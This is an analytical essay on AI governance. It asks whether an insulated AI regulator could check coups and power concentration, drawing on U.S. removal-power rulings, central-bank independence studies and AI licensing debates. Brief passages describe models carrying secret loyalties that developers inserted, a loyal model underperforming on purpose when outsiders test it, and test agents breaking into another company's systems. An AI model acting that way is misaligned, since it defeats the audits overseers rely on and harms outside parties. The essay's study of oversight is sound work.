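Forethought's report proposes rules for the legitimate use of AI, technical measures to enforce them, and many parties with the knowledge and power to intervene, rather than a single insulated agency. It suggests that regulation could require companies to seek approval before certain dangerous developments or deployments, but it also calls on governments to build technical expertise in both the executive and the legislature. It recommends sharing information that is too sensitive to publish with company employees, executive officials, legislators from all major parties and outside expert bodies.

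If all of these people see the same evidence, a president has to silence many of them instead of one. An insulated regulator could still add a full-time staff with legal power to inspect companies and stop them, which the others mostly lack. Legislators have other work, and private auditors need permission to enter. The authors' reasoning therefore supports such a regulator as one check among several and counts against making everyone else rely on it for information.

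In an interview with AXRP, Davidson said that carefully regulating several private AI projects would probably reduce the risk of a coup more than having a single government-run project. One reason is that two companies that develop their models separately could use them to inspect each other's models for hidden loyalties. The military could also let one company's AI control a robot and give another company's AI the ability to shut it down. Even a highly independent regulator would remove this safeguard if it drove all but one developer out of business.

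Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, also favour spreading authority. They treat some advanced AI systems as centres of power in their own right and propose checks and balances among the public, the state, companies and those systems. Their case for several overseers is largely conceptual, and they do not measure how much better several would perform than one.

One objection to all of these remedies is that a determined leader could remove them. The Forethought paper accepts this for some measures but argues that other powerful people would resist losing information or influence they already had. A government also cannot change a supplier's terms of service on its own, but it can punish a supplier that insists on them. The Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 is a reason to doubt how well such terms would hold.

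### Concentration without a coup

A few people might come to control the most important decisions without anyone seizing power. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagined a future United States that still holds elections. Small groups within the parties choose the candidates using AI systems that favour the technology companies running them. Hardly anyone has a job, so candidates compete to offer the best handouts. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and most people go along with it because they are getting richer.

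Money could drive part of this process. Governments now have a reason to care for their citizens, because healthy and educated workers pay more tax. If AI companies supplied most of the revenue, governments would depend on those companies instead. Hadshar compares this to oil-rich autocracies, whose rulers can neglect the public because oil funds the state. People could also come to understand events less well. If the world changes too fast to follow without AI advisers, and those advisers favour the companies that made them, the public may not notice what it is losing.

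A regulator could test popular AI advisers for this kind of bias and publish how much computing power each company controls. But most of the process might be legal, and much of it would fall under tax, competition and election law. A commission with emergency powers over dangerous models might never face an emergency that allowed it to use those powers. The case for an insulated regulator is therefore weaker here than for coups, where someone eventually has to give an order that another person could block.

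Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours also contains a fictional story about an oversight body that fails. In it, a council of officials and company executives directs all American AI development. The leading company holds three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president proposes to block that company's merger with a rival, the council's models predict economic collapse and the proposal fails. Any regulator that relies on the companies it oversees for analysis faces a similar danger, though a fictional story cannot show how likely it is.

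Hadshar prefers remedies that work through many institutions. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed her, lists public tools for fact-checking and forecasting, more widely distributed computing power, and access to frontier AI for legislators, judges and investigative journalists as well as the executive. Hadshar is unsure which of these matters most. She also accepts in her profile that power may stay dispersed anyway, for instance if automating AI research speeds it up only a little and no developer gains a lasting lead.

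### A worked example

For a regulator to stop a seizure of power, it has to have jurisdiction over the system involved, detect the misuse, refuse to yield when the suspect pushes back, and be obeyed. Suppose that the chances of these are 0.7, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5, where each figure assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. These numbers are invented for illustration. The chance that the check works is their product:

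0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.168, or about 17%.

Now suppose the president can fire the regulator's head, which lowers the chance of refusal to 0.3. The result drops to 0.063, or about 6%. The table adds three more cases, also with invented numbers.

| Regulator | Jurisdiction | Detection | Refusal | Obedience | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulated | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 17% |
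| Head can be fired | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 6% |
| Insulated, but with little reach into classified systems | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 7% |
| Insulated, but far behind developers technically | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6% |
| Insulated and more widely obeyed | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 27% |

Insulation makes success almost three times as likely in this example, but the regulator still fails about five times in six. Even a head who never yielded would succeed only 21% of the time, because insulation makes the head less likely to yield but doesn't change the other factors. A regulator that cannot inspect classified systems, or cannot understand what it finds there, gains almost nothing from insulation.

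Insulation might also affect the other factors a little. A whistleblower may be more willing to approach an official the president cannot fire, which would improve detection. But a president may share fewer secrets with an agency he does not control.

The example also covers only attempts already under way. Forethought expects that many leaders would seize power only if they had an easy chance. A regulator that removed such chances, for example by making unmonitored access difficult, could prevent attempts that it might not have stopped once they began. Courts, legislators and officials might also block an attempt that the regulator missed, so a country's chance of escaping a coup could be higher than 17%.

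### Military and classified systems

A civilian regulator is least likely to reach the AI systems that would be most useful for a coup. According to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons in the United States, and the executive could rescind it at any time. No specific rules cover the military's use of general-purpose AI. Companies often cannot monitor this use because their contracts forbid them to keep the data, and legislators often lack access to the data. AI is already replacing staff on Project Maven, the department's system for analysing video, where 20 people now do work that once took 2,000, according to LawAI, a legal research group.

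A regulator of commercial AI could inspect a model before the military bought it, and might find a hidden loyalty that the developer had inserted. The regulator would not see how the military later modified the model or who could give the model orders. Congress could extend the regulator's authority to classified systems, but its inspectors would need security clearances, which the executive grants.

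Executive Order 14409 leaves it to the executive branch to decide which frontier AI models the order covers. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standards and decides which models meet them. The Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody outside the agency checks these decisions. It proposes a role for federally funded research centres, but the Defense Department would choose the centres, so they would offer more expertise than independence.

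Forethought's 2026 proposals would use existing institutions instead of creating an AI regulator. They would require the government to record its use of AI comprehensively and preserve those records under federal law. Software would flag suspicious activity to congressional committees or to a body like the secret court that reviews intelligence surveillance. Whistleblowers in national security could speak to Congress, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, would gain more capacity to examine classified AI. Congress could also limit how much autonomous force one person may command. Forethought suggests attaching such rules to the defence and intelligence bills that Congress has to pass every year.

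This route has an advantage over a new agency because some of these bodies already handle secrets and the president does not appoint legislators. But Congress cannot write a rule for every system in advance. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* argues that Congress cannot foresee the many design choices involved and would be unwise to rely on the executive's good faith instead. A permanent body with technical staff is therefore still needed, either within Congress or as an insulated regulator.

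Some limits would reduce the need for detection. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Government Surveillance Reform Act* (2026) supports a bipartisan bill that would close legal loopholes in the government's collection of data about Americans. The executive branch would then have less data for AI to analyse, even if nobody was watching the AI. But the bill would do little about a loyal robot army, and someone would still have to check that agencies obeyed the law.

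### Technical lag behind developers

A regulator may have the legal right to inspect a system and still fail to understand it. Forethought warns that auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, and so miss loyalties that the company's best models have hidden. A secretly loyal model could also underperform on purpose when outsiders test it. If AI research speeds up, a delay of a few months could leave the regulator's tools far behind. If there is only one leading developer, the problem might have no solution, because nobody else would have comparable AI and the regulator could not trust the developer's systems to audit themselves.

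One proposal is to give auditors and evaluators the same research tools that the company's own staff use. A regulator could make this a condition of approval, and could use a rival company's models for a second opinion. Both steps require legal power and money, but neither depends much on whether the president can fire the head of the regulator.

AI may also make some oversight easier. Forethought points out that AI systems reason in writing and create records automatically, so other AI systems can search those records for signs of misuse. Human officials leave far less evidence of what they were thinking. This advantage disappears if the suspect controls the records or the systems that search them, so the regulator would need its own copies and search tools.

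### Orders without force

A regulator has no police or soldiers of its own. If a company ignores an order to stop using a model, the regulator can ask a court to enforce it, and the government can send officers to shut down a data centre. But the officers who would enforce an order against a president work for the president. The worked example uses a single figure of 0.5 for obedience, although obedience is likely to differ greatly between the two cases. If the figure is 0.9 for a company head and 0.2 for a president, which are also invented numbers, the insulated regulator's chance of success is about 30% against the company head and 7% against the president.

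Even so, an order that nobody can enforce may affect what people do. In AXRP's interview, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers in a coup mostly want to be on the winning side. A small group can win by convincing everyone else that it already has the army's support, even if most soldiers privately oppose it. A regulator's public finding that a president had tampered with military AI could make this bluff harder, because officers would know that their colleagues had heard the same news. This would only work if officers trusted the regulator and heard the finding before the plotters controlled the main channels of communication.

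During South Korea's constitutional crisis of 2024, several military commanders refused orders, which Forethought thinks probably prevented a greater catastrophe. No AI regulator was involved, and such refusals would not be possible in a military that had replaced its commanders with obedient machines. As automation spreads, a regulator's orders to people become less effective, so the regulator would do the most good by setting requirements for military systems before the armed forces deploy them.

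Congress could try to solve the problem by building the regulator's approval into the AI systems themselves. Forethought's report discusses remote off-switches for autonomous weapons and a requirement that several people approve any large operation, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful orders. If the regulator's approval were also required, a president could not simply ignore it. But the report warns against training widely deployed AI to defer completely to any committee, since the committee could then stage a coup itself. Courts do not pose this danger today because people would stop obeying a supreme court that claimed the powers of the president and the legislature without legal basis, whereas machines trained to always follow the regulator's orders would keep obeying it.

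## Whether legal independence survives a president who opposes it

The last premise of the check argument is that legislators can make a regulator's independence survive a president who opposes it. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that presidents may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. In a separate case that day, it stopped President Trump, at least for now, from dismissing a governor of the Federal Reserve. An AI regulator that could license or halt systems would be much more like the Federal Trade Commission than the Federal Reserve.

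### The dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter

The Federal Trade Commission enforces competition and consumer protection law. Congress created it in 1914 with five members, no more than three of them from one party. They serve seven-year terms, and the statute lets the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump fired the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these. According to the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), he told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

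Slaughter sued with a strong precedent on her side. President Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative member of the same commission, because he wanted someone more sympathetic to the New Deal. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) the Court unanimously upheld the commissioners' protection. It reasoned that they exercised no part of the executive power, because they mainly helped Congress by investigating and the courts by recommending remedies. Courts at first applied that ruling broadly to agencies run by boards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), and Congress later created dozens of them.

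A district judge followed the precedent and ordered the government to let Slaughter work. The Supreme Court suspended that order while it considered the case, then ruled against her 6–3. The Court had explained its approach to such interim decisions in *Trump v. Boyle* (2025), a case about another dismissed official. It said the government risks more harm if a dismissed official keeps using executive power than the official risks by being kept out of the job.

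Slaughter therefore spent most of the 15 months before the final ruling out of office, even though the 1935 precedent still stood. In the coup scenarios that worry supporters of an AI regulator, a president who wanted to misuse an AI system might need to keep the regulator from acting for only a few weeks.

### The majority's reasoning and what it leaves open

Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority. His argument runs roughly as follows:

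1. The Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who must see that the laws are carried out.
2. No president can do this alone, so subordinates have to use some of that power for him.
3. The president can answer for what they do only if he can dismiss those he no longer trusts.
4. The commissioners make binding rules, decide cases against companies and sue for penalties, all of which are uses of executive power.

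Conclusion: Congress cannot stop the president from dismissing them.

Roberts based the third step on a debate in the First Congress in 1789, which he read as settling that the president can remove executive officers, and on *Myers v. United States* (1926), a case about a dismissed postmaster. Justice Sonia Sotomayor disputed this history in her dissent. She wrote that the Constitution mentions removal only in connection with impeachment, and that Alexander Hamilton said before ratification that dismissals would require the Senate's consent. She read the 1789 debate as settling whether the president had any power to remove officers, but not whether Congress could limit that power. She added that Congress has created commissions with protected members since 1887, and that more than a dozen presidents accepted this.

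Historians will go on arguing, but the fourth step already covers most proposals for an AI regulator, including Sunstein's commission. The Supreme Court did leave some other functions open:

| What a body does | How *Slaughter* treats it | Can Congress protect its heads? |
|---|---|---|
| Makes binding rules, penalizes companies or sues them | Executive power | No |
| Investigates and reports to Congress | Possibly just help for Congress | Perhaps |
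| Decides disputes as a specialized court, like the Tax Court | Undecided | Unclear |
| Conducts monetary policy, like the Federal Reserve | Possibly a unique historical role | Yes, under *Cook* |

Licensing and halting would almost certainly belong in the first row, because both apply a law to particular companies. A body that only studied frontier models and reported its findings to Congress might fit in the second. Congress can therefore probably protect the heads of a weak AI body but not a strong one. In response, some lawyers look to private verifiers, whom the president does not employ.

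When the Court finds a removal protection unconstitutional, it usually strikes out that protection and leaves the rest of the statute in place. If Congress created a licensing commission with for-cause protection anyway, the president would probably end up controlling it. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, warned of the same thing happening to existing agencies. Congress gave them broad powers to make rules and judge disputes, perhaps only because it thought presidents could not direct them. Now presidents can, and Congress may need enough votes to override a veto if it wants to take those powers back.

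Gorsuch imagined a company out of favour with the White House. It might fend off an investigation by the communications commission, then face a hostile rule from the trade commission and prosecution for a crime the securities regulator had just defined. What happened to Anthropic makes the example seem realistic.

Congress could guard against this by providing that an AI regulator's licensing powers lapse if a court strikes down its members' protection from being fired. The clause would keep the powers away from the president, but then nobody could use them against a dangerous system. A president who disliked AI regulation could end it by firing a commissioner and winning in court.

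The ruling may also apply to officials below agency heads. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the majority's language was "exceptionally broad" and made no exception for civil service protections. Sotomayor made a similar point. Technical staff also exercise some executive power, so the argument for an unbroken chain of command seems to cover them, and the government's lawyer did not deny that it extends at least to lower-ranking officers. The Court has not ruled on whether it covers technical staff, and older decisions still support protecting them. If the Court overturned those decisions, presidents could fire the technical staff Mukunda worries about even if the courts struck down the February personnel rule.

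### The exception for the Federal Reserve

The second case began in August 2025, when the head of the federal housing finance agency accused Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, of mortgage fraud. Trump fired her within days, though her term was due to run until 2038. No president had tried to fire a governor before in the central bank's 111-year history. The law lets presidents remove governors only "for cause", and Trump said the accusation was cause enough. *Supreme Court says Trump can't fire Fed governor* (Mueller, 2026) described the allegations as unproven.

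In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court voted five to four to let Cook stay in office while her lawsuit continues. It ruled on the narrow ground that the statute required the president to tell Cook what the evidence was, give her some way to respond and set a deadline for her response, and that he had done none of this properly. The Court did not decide whether the mortgage allegations, if true, would justify dismissal, or whether the Constitution separately entitled her to a hearing. Trump could therefore give her proper notice, consider her answer and try again to dismiss her.

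A second attempt would still face obstacles. The Supreme Court rejected the government's argument that only the president can judge what counts as cause. Judges must consider how serious the alleged misconduct is, whether it has anything to do with the governor's duties, and whether it shows real unfitness or is an excuse to install someone the president prefers. The Court held that judges will defer to the president to some extent but need not be naive about his motives.

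*Cook* also upheld the protection itself. The majority traced the Federal Reserve to the First and Second Banks of the United States, chartered by Congress in 1791 and 1816 and largely controlled by private stockholders. The founders feared that even a suspicion of political meddling would ruin a national bank's credit. The Federal Reserve keeps some of the old structure, since commercial banks own its regional branches and it sets its own budget. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* attributes the result to the Federal Reserve's unique role in monetary policy.

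### Whether an AI regulator could claim the same exception

A supporter of an insulated AI regulator could argue that the reason for the Federal Reserve's exception also applies to AI. Presidents may want to lower interest rates before an election and leave the next government to deal with inflation, so someone else should control the money supply. A president who controlled frontier AI would be similarly tempted to use it to stay in power, and the consequences would be harder to reverse. Sotomayor asked why the principle should stop at monetary policy once the Court accepts that the founders wanted some functions kept away from politics. The Court also said that this tradition need not remain "trapped in amber". The Federal Reserve itself can seek penalties of up to $1 million a day, so having some ordinary regulatory powers evidently does not disqualify a body from the exception.

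The opposing argument starts from the majority's description of the exception, which covers an institution that follows "the distinct historical tradition" of two particular banks. The founding generation set up no independent body to license a technology. A general rule letting Congress insulate any function a president might abuse would also have saved the trade commission, since a president can use competition law against his enemies. AI also affects defence and foreign policy, where courts are especially reluctant to limit presidents.

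The second argument is a much better prediction of what this Court would do. *Slaughter* rejected a test that would have judges ask whether Congress had good reasons for making an agency independent, and an AI regulator's claim to independence depends on that kind of test. Copying the central bank's form, for instance by having AI companies own regional testing institutes, would not provide the central bank's history. It would also give the industry a formal share in its own regulator.

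Congress could instead assign AI oversight to the Federal Reserve. Sotomayor asked what would happen if Congress gave the Fed functions beyond its historical ones, and the majority did not answer. A court might uphold the whole arrangement or let the president control only the AI work. Doing so would risk the independence of monetary policy for a task in which the Fed has no particular expertise.

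### Presidential control and accountability to voters

The majority bases its case for presidential control on accountability as well as eighteenth-century history. When an agency uses power badly, Roberts wrote, voters should know "whom to blame" and whom to fire. They can't know this if several officials share responsibility and none of them answers to anyone on the ballot. In *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, an article for the Pacific Legal Foundation, which campaigns for limits on government, Caruso (2026) says insulated commissioners could make policy and judge disputes with "no meaningful check on their power", which would make an insulated regulator itself a concentration of power.

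Staggered terms would reduce voters' control over an AI commission. If the commission had five members serving seven-year terms, a seat would open about every 17 months. If nobody left early, a new president would wait between 34 and 50 months to fill three seats, a majority, and a presidential term lasts 48 months. Voters who elected that president to loosen or tighten AI rules might see no change until the next election. The president would have a majority sooner if some existing members already agreed with him, and later if the Senate delayed his nominees.

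Sotomayor replied that presidents had considerable influence over the trade commission even before *Slaughter*. They chose its chair, shaped its budget and could remove members who neglected their duties, and its priorities changed noticeably from one administration to the next. She accepted that accountability is valuable but thought Congress could reasonably weigh it against stability and impartiality. The cap on party membership could not preserve that impartiality by itself, since by the time of the ruling the commission had only two members left, both Republicans.

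The more direct reply is that one elected person who controls every agency also has concentrated power. Gorsuch made this point while agreeing with the majority. He called electoral accountability a good thing that "cannot be the only thing" and quoted James Madison's warning against gathering all powers in the same hands, even elected ones. Roberts answered that presidents are not all-powerful and cited cases in which the Court had ruled against them. But those checks come from judges whom the president cannot dismiss, which fits poorly with the idea that officials should answer to voters through him.

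Elections are also an imprecise way to supervise a regulator, because voters choose a president only once every four years and must weigh AI alongside wars, taxes and every other issue. A president in his second term cannot run again, so voters cannot vote him out.

Roberts added that regulators independent of the president are still subject to politics, because their independence tends to increase Congress's influence. He cited a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, one of the dissenters. If this is right, it weakens his own charge that independent regulators answer to nobody, since power would move from the president to another elected branch, whose members come from both parties and every state. Critics could still object that a few committee chairs, whom most Americans cannot vote for or against, may hold most of that influence.

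The accountability argument is strongest for ordinary policy choices, such as how much risk to accept in return for faster medical research. Reasonable people disagree about these, and there is no obvious reason why five commissioners should overrule an election. The argument is weakest when the regulator has to decide whether the president is misusing AI, because the president would then be overseeing the body that is judging him. If Congress could insulate only some decisions, it would give up the least accountability by insulating decisions of this second kind. *Slaughter* does not let Congress make this distinction for a body with executive power.

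### How far formal independence works in practice

Most countries have no rule like the one in *Slaughter*, so their experience helps show what legal protection achieves when it is valid. In *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (2013), Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop found that regulators with stronger legal protection tend to be more independent in practice. This supports the argument that an insulated regulator checks concentration of power, though an average across agencies is weak evidence of what happens when a leader is determined to get his way.

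Martino Maggetti reached a less encouraging result in an earlier study, *De Facto Independence After Delegation* (2007). He examined 16 regulators in western Europe and concluded that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. An agency's age, the number of political actors able to block change, and its links with regulators abroad also mattered. Sixteen cases are too few to reliably estimate how much each factor contributes. The two studies are compatible if law usually helps but other conditions can cancel its effect or substitute for it.

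The statute that created the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission never said that presidents need a reason to remove its members, but everyone behaved as if it did. Gorsuch noted that this omission had generally not prevented the commission from being independent until *Slaughter*. The presidential promise that Sunstein suggests for an AI commission would rely on the same kind of custom, which can last for decades until a president decides to ignore it.

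Central banks provide more data because economists have long recorded when their governors leave. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, by Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992), covers up to 72 countries between 1950 and 1989. It scores each bank's statute and counts how often its governor changed. Stronger legal independence went with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where inflation was higher when governors changed often. Argentina replaced its governor almost once a year on average. Where governments routinely ignored the law, how often a bank's governor changed was a better guide to its independence than its statute.

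Turnover among central bank governors is an imperfect measure of independence too, since an obedient governor may keep the job for years. It also partly reflects events that have nothing to do with independence. *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose Their Job?* (2008), by Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and Jakob de Haan, used data on 137 countries from 1970 to 2004 and found that governors were more likely to leave office when inflation was high, when the political system was unstable and around elections. High inflation can therefore cause dismissals as well as result from them.

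*Replacing a "Disobedient" Central Bank Governor with a "Docile" One* (Guillermo Vuletin and Ling Zhu, 2011) covers 42 countries from 1972 to 2006. Inflation rose when a government removed a governor early and appointed an ally, but not after other early departures. This suggests that much of the harm comes from the choice of successor. For-cause protection delays that choice without restricting it, so a party that controls appointments can wait for the incumbent's term to end and then appoint an ally.

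### Turkey's central bank governors, 2019–2021

Legal independence can fail quickly, as it did in Turkey. A 2001 reform let the central bank choose its monetary policy instruments, and the law allowed a governor to be dismissed only on narrow grounds. In 2018 Turkey adopted an executive presidency, and new decrees let President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan appoint governors himself. Erdoğan believed that high interest rates cause inflation, a view most economists reject.

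He dismissed three governors in less than two years:

- Murat Çetinkaya lost his post in July 2019, before his term ended, after keeping the main interest rate at 24%. Erdoğan said openly that the governor had not followed instructions to cut it.
- Murat Uysal, his successor, cut the rate to 8.25% by May 2020. Erdoğan removed him that November after the Turkish lira had fallen to record lows.
- Naci Ağbal, a former finance minister, raised the rate to 19%. Erdoğan dismissed him in March 2021, two days after the last increase.

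The fourth governor, Şahap Kavcıoğlu, had criticized high interest rates in a newspaper column. He cut rates from 19% to 14% in late 2021 while inflation was rising. Official inflation passed 85% in October 2022, although higher energy prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine also contributed.

The clause letting the bank choose its own instruments remained in the law throughout, so anyone judging the bank's independence by that clause would have missed the change. Critics argued that the first dismissal was illegal, but no court put any of the three governors back in office. Cook kept her job because a judge ordered it and the government obeyed. Whether courts could enforce the protection explains more of the difference between the two cases than its wording does.

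An AI regulator could be easier to subdue than a central bank. When Erdoğan fired Ağbal, the governor of Turkey's central bank, the lira lost as much as 15% of its value as soon as markets opened, so everyone could see that investors were alarmed. This did not save Ağbal, but it made the dismissal costly. Nothing comparable would happen if a president replaced an AI regulator with someone who approved whatever he asked for, and the harm might stay secret for years.

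### Which constraints help democracies survive

Political scientists have also studied what stops elected leaders from dismantling democracy, which is closer to the fear behind the check argument than inflation is. In *How Democracies Prevail*, Vanessa Boese, Amanda Edgell and colleagues (2021) used data on democracies around the world since 1900 to study separately whether a democracy starts to decline and whether it survives once it has started. They counted 59 episodes of decline since 1993, which led to the breakdown of 36 democracies. Only about one in five democracies that began to decline avoided breakdown.

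Democracies were more resilient where courts strongly constrained the executive. They were also more resilient where the country had past experience of strong democratic institutions. Richer countries were less likely to begin a democratic decline, but wealth did not clearly help to stop one under way. These are correlations, and the cause is hard to establish. Independent courts may protect democracy, but leaders who respect democracy also leave courts alone.

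The study does not measure the independence of regulators. Its data on courts, such as whether governments obey rulings they dislike, come from V-Dem, a project that asks experts to rate political institutions. V-Dem also asks whether bodies such as an auditor, a prosecutor or an ombudsman would investigate wrongdoing by officials. An AI regulator that monitored the executive would resemble these bodies in that respect, but the question groups several of them together and does not cover licensing or halting technology.

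*What Halts Democratic Erosion?* (Melis Laebens and Anna Lührmann, 2021) examines Benin, Ecuador and South Korea, where decline stopped before democracy collapsed. In each country, pressure came from several sources at once, including courts or parliaments, civil society and rivals for office. This pressure stopped the decline when institutional limits, such as presidential term limits, coincided with public anger over corruption or a weak economy.

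If this pattern applies to AI, it supports Forethought's preference for many checks, and an insulated regulator would help most by producing evidence that judges, legislators and the public can act on. No study yet estimates how much a regulator adds where courts are strong, or whether it adds anything where they are weak.

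## How control over access to AI becomes a source of power

According to the gatekeeper argument, the ordinary work of licensing frontier AI can give officials leverage, meaning the ability to get people to do things that the statute does not let officials order. To license a system, officials have to decide which companies may proceed, set conditions, learn how the system works and run it themselves. They can gain leverage from this work even if they are honest and nobody has captured the regulator.

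### From a licence to leverage

Deciding who may proceed is a valuable power because delay is expensive. A company with a finished model has already paid for it, and rivals catch up while it waits. Suppose that a model would earn $10 million a day and that officials could hold it up for 90 days without breaking any law. The company sees a 20% chance that they will do so if it annoys them. Its expected loss is:

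0.2 × 90 × $10 million = $180 million.

With these made-up numbers, the company should grant any request that costs it less than $180 million, even if nobody threatens it and it thinks officials would probably do nothing. Companies can sue over unreasonable delay, but the lawsuit may well last longer than the delay.

The law protects a company better once it has a licence. American courts generally require an agency to give notice and a hearing before it takes away something a person is legally entitled to, but an applicant usually has no such entitlement yet. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), which examines the legal risks of licensing models, concludes that the government would have to define clearly when developers gain a legal interest in their models. If Congress set that moment late, officials would have the most leverage over a company just after it had spent its money.

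A regulator can use conditions on an approval to control matters that no rule covers. When the Federal Communications Commission approved Comcast's purchase of NBCUniversal in 2011, Comcast promised to sell cheap internet access to poor families and to follow the commission's rules against favouring some online traffic. A court struck down most of those rules in 2014, but Comcast's promise bound it until 2018. An AI regulator could seek similar promises, such as free access for public hospitals. It could also ask a developer to make its model avoid a subject that embarrasses the regulator.

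To judge a system, officials must also see information that companies keep secret from one another. S. 2938, a Senate bill from 2025, would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) at the energy secretary's request, according to Congress Docket. A company that refused could not release its system, and the text on congress.wiki sets a fine of at least $1 million a day for violations.

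Officials running such a programme would know which company was ahead and which was hiding a safety problem. Federal law makes it a crime for them to disclose trade secrets, but they could still use what they know, for example by timing a decision to help a favoured company. Because some of the programme's tests would be classified, outsiders would struggle to check whether the stated reason for a decision was the real one.

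A regulator that tests AI systems also gets to run them, sometimes before release and with their safeguards off. If it halts a model, it might be the only body outside the company able to use that model. Its staff could ask the model to predict how Congress would vote on their budget or to find weaknesses in their critics. Congress could forbid such uses, confine testing to isolated machines and have another body keep records of every session. These limits would also stop inspectors from freely using the strongest AI in their own audits.

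### Why a general-purpose technology widens the leverage

A nuclear regulator has leverage over electricity companies and their suppliers. But frontier AI has uses in nearly every field, so conditions on a handful of models can affect hospitals, schools, newspapers and armies. A regulator that approved a model only if the model refused questions about medicines would change medical practice without having any authority over doctors.

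*The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, published soon after the 2023 Senate hearing by the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, argues that an agency with jurisdiction over all uses of AI would become a "shadow legislator", replacing Congress and parts of many other agencies. The institute accepts that AI has a common core of technical knowledge. But it argues that an engineer can understand a model without knowing how much risk to accept in policing or in music, and that dozens of agencies already have expertise in judging such risks. It adds that the United States has never had a regulator for software, computers or consumer electronics.

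The charge fits a regulator of all AI applications better than one that covers only frontier models. A commission that only tested whether models help people make biological weapons would have no reason to set policy on music. But its remit might grow. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warns that the meaning of terms like "dangerous capabilities" is neither self-evident nor value-neutral. If officials decided that persuasion was a dangerous capability, they would gain a say over political speech.

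Drug approval is the usual model for licensing AI. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call that system approval regulation, in which the government requires experiments and bases its licensing decision at least partly on the results. They think a simple copy would suit frontier AI badly, partly because the product is hard to define and partly because nobody can put reliable probabilities on the risks. Both problems give officials more discretion. A drug company applies to sell a particular compound for a particular illness, but nobody can list everything a general-purpose model might do, so an official looking for a reason to refuse could always name a use the developer had not tested.

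### When a veto turns into control

Officials with only a veto have a narrower power than officials who can issue commands. They can keep a model off the market, but they cannot make anyone build one, use it against protesters or give it to a political party. The coups in Forethought's scenarios need AI systems that act. Regulators with a veto could obstruct, extract favours or block an ally's competitors, but the ally would have to carry out the coup. In 2026 Hegseth threatened to order Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions, while Lutnick's June order only forbade access.

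A veto over releases comes close to a command when the developer has to release something. Suppose a developer could release a model in any of ten versions. Officials who may reject only one have little influence, but if they may reject as many as they like, they can turn down nine and leave the developer with the tenth or nothing. A company with other profitable products may choose to release nothing, but one that has borrowed heavily to train the model probably cannot.

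Control over access gives officials more power when companies need approval often. The R Street Institute points out that developers update AI systems weekly or even daily. If each update needs permission, officials can veto the next version from a company that resisted them on the last one. They also have more power if they can set different conditions for rivals or say privately what would satisfy them.

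Congress could limit a regulator's power over access to AI by requiring published criteria, equal conditions for all developers and a deadline after which approval is automatic. Each of these has a drawback for safety. Developers can train a model to pass a published test, and automatic approval lets a dangerous system through if the regulator is short of staff. A president or Congress that wanted this result could cut the regulator's budget.

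The Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would create a narrower veto. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A company has less reason to win the goodwill of officials who can act only in an emergency. But the secretary, who works for the president, would decide what counts as an emergency.

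### Howard's argument that restriction creates the imbalance

The best-known statement of the gatekeeper argument is older than these bills. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, set it out in July 2023 in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, in that nobody can guarantee it will never cause harm.
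2. Regulators who insist on safe models must therefore keep most people away from the full model and leave them with a restricted service such as ChatGPT.
3. The few people with full access will have far more power than everyone else, partly because they can use one model to build a better one.
4. Others will try to join them by stealing a model, paying to train one, or taking a post at a leading company or in the government department that decides.

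Conclusion: rules meant to protect society from powerful AI create an imbalance of power that could destroy it.

Howard thinks licensing makes the imbalance worse, because newcomers would need permission to match the best existing models. He calls the licensing board "potentially the most powerful group in the world". He would instead regulate harmful uses, require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and support open-source models that anyone can download and change.

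Howard's argument applies to any licensing plan that leaves a company's own staff with exclusive access. But even without a regulator, companies keep their best models to themselves to protect their investment. Howard also lists other causes of concentration, such as Google's data and its own chips. A licensing law would widen a gap that already exists, and how much would depend on whether outsiders could have kept up without the law.

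In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The incident weakens Howard's claim that developing a model cannot be harmful because models do nothing until someone uses them. Testing is a use in some sense, but a law about what customers do with AI would not have covered this test.

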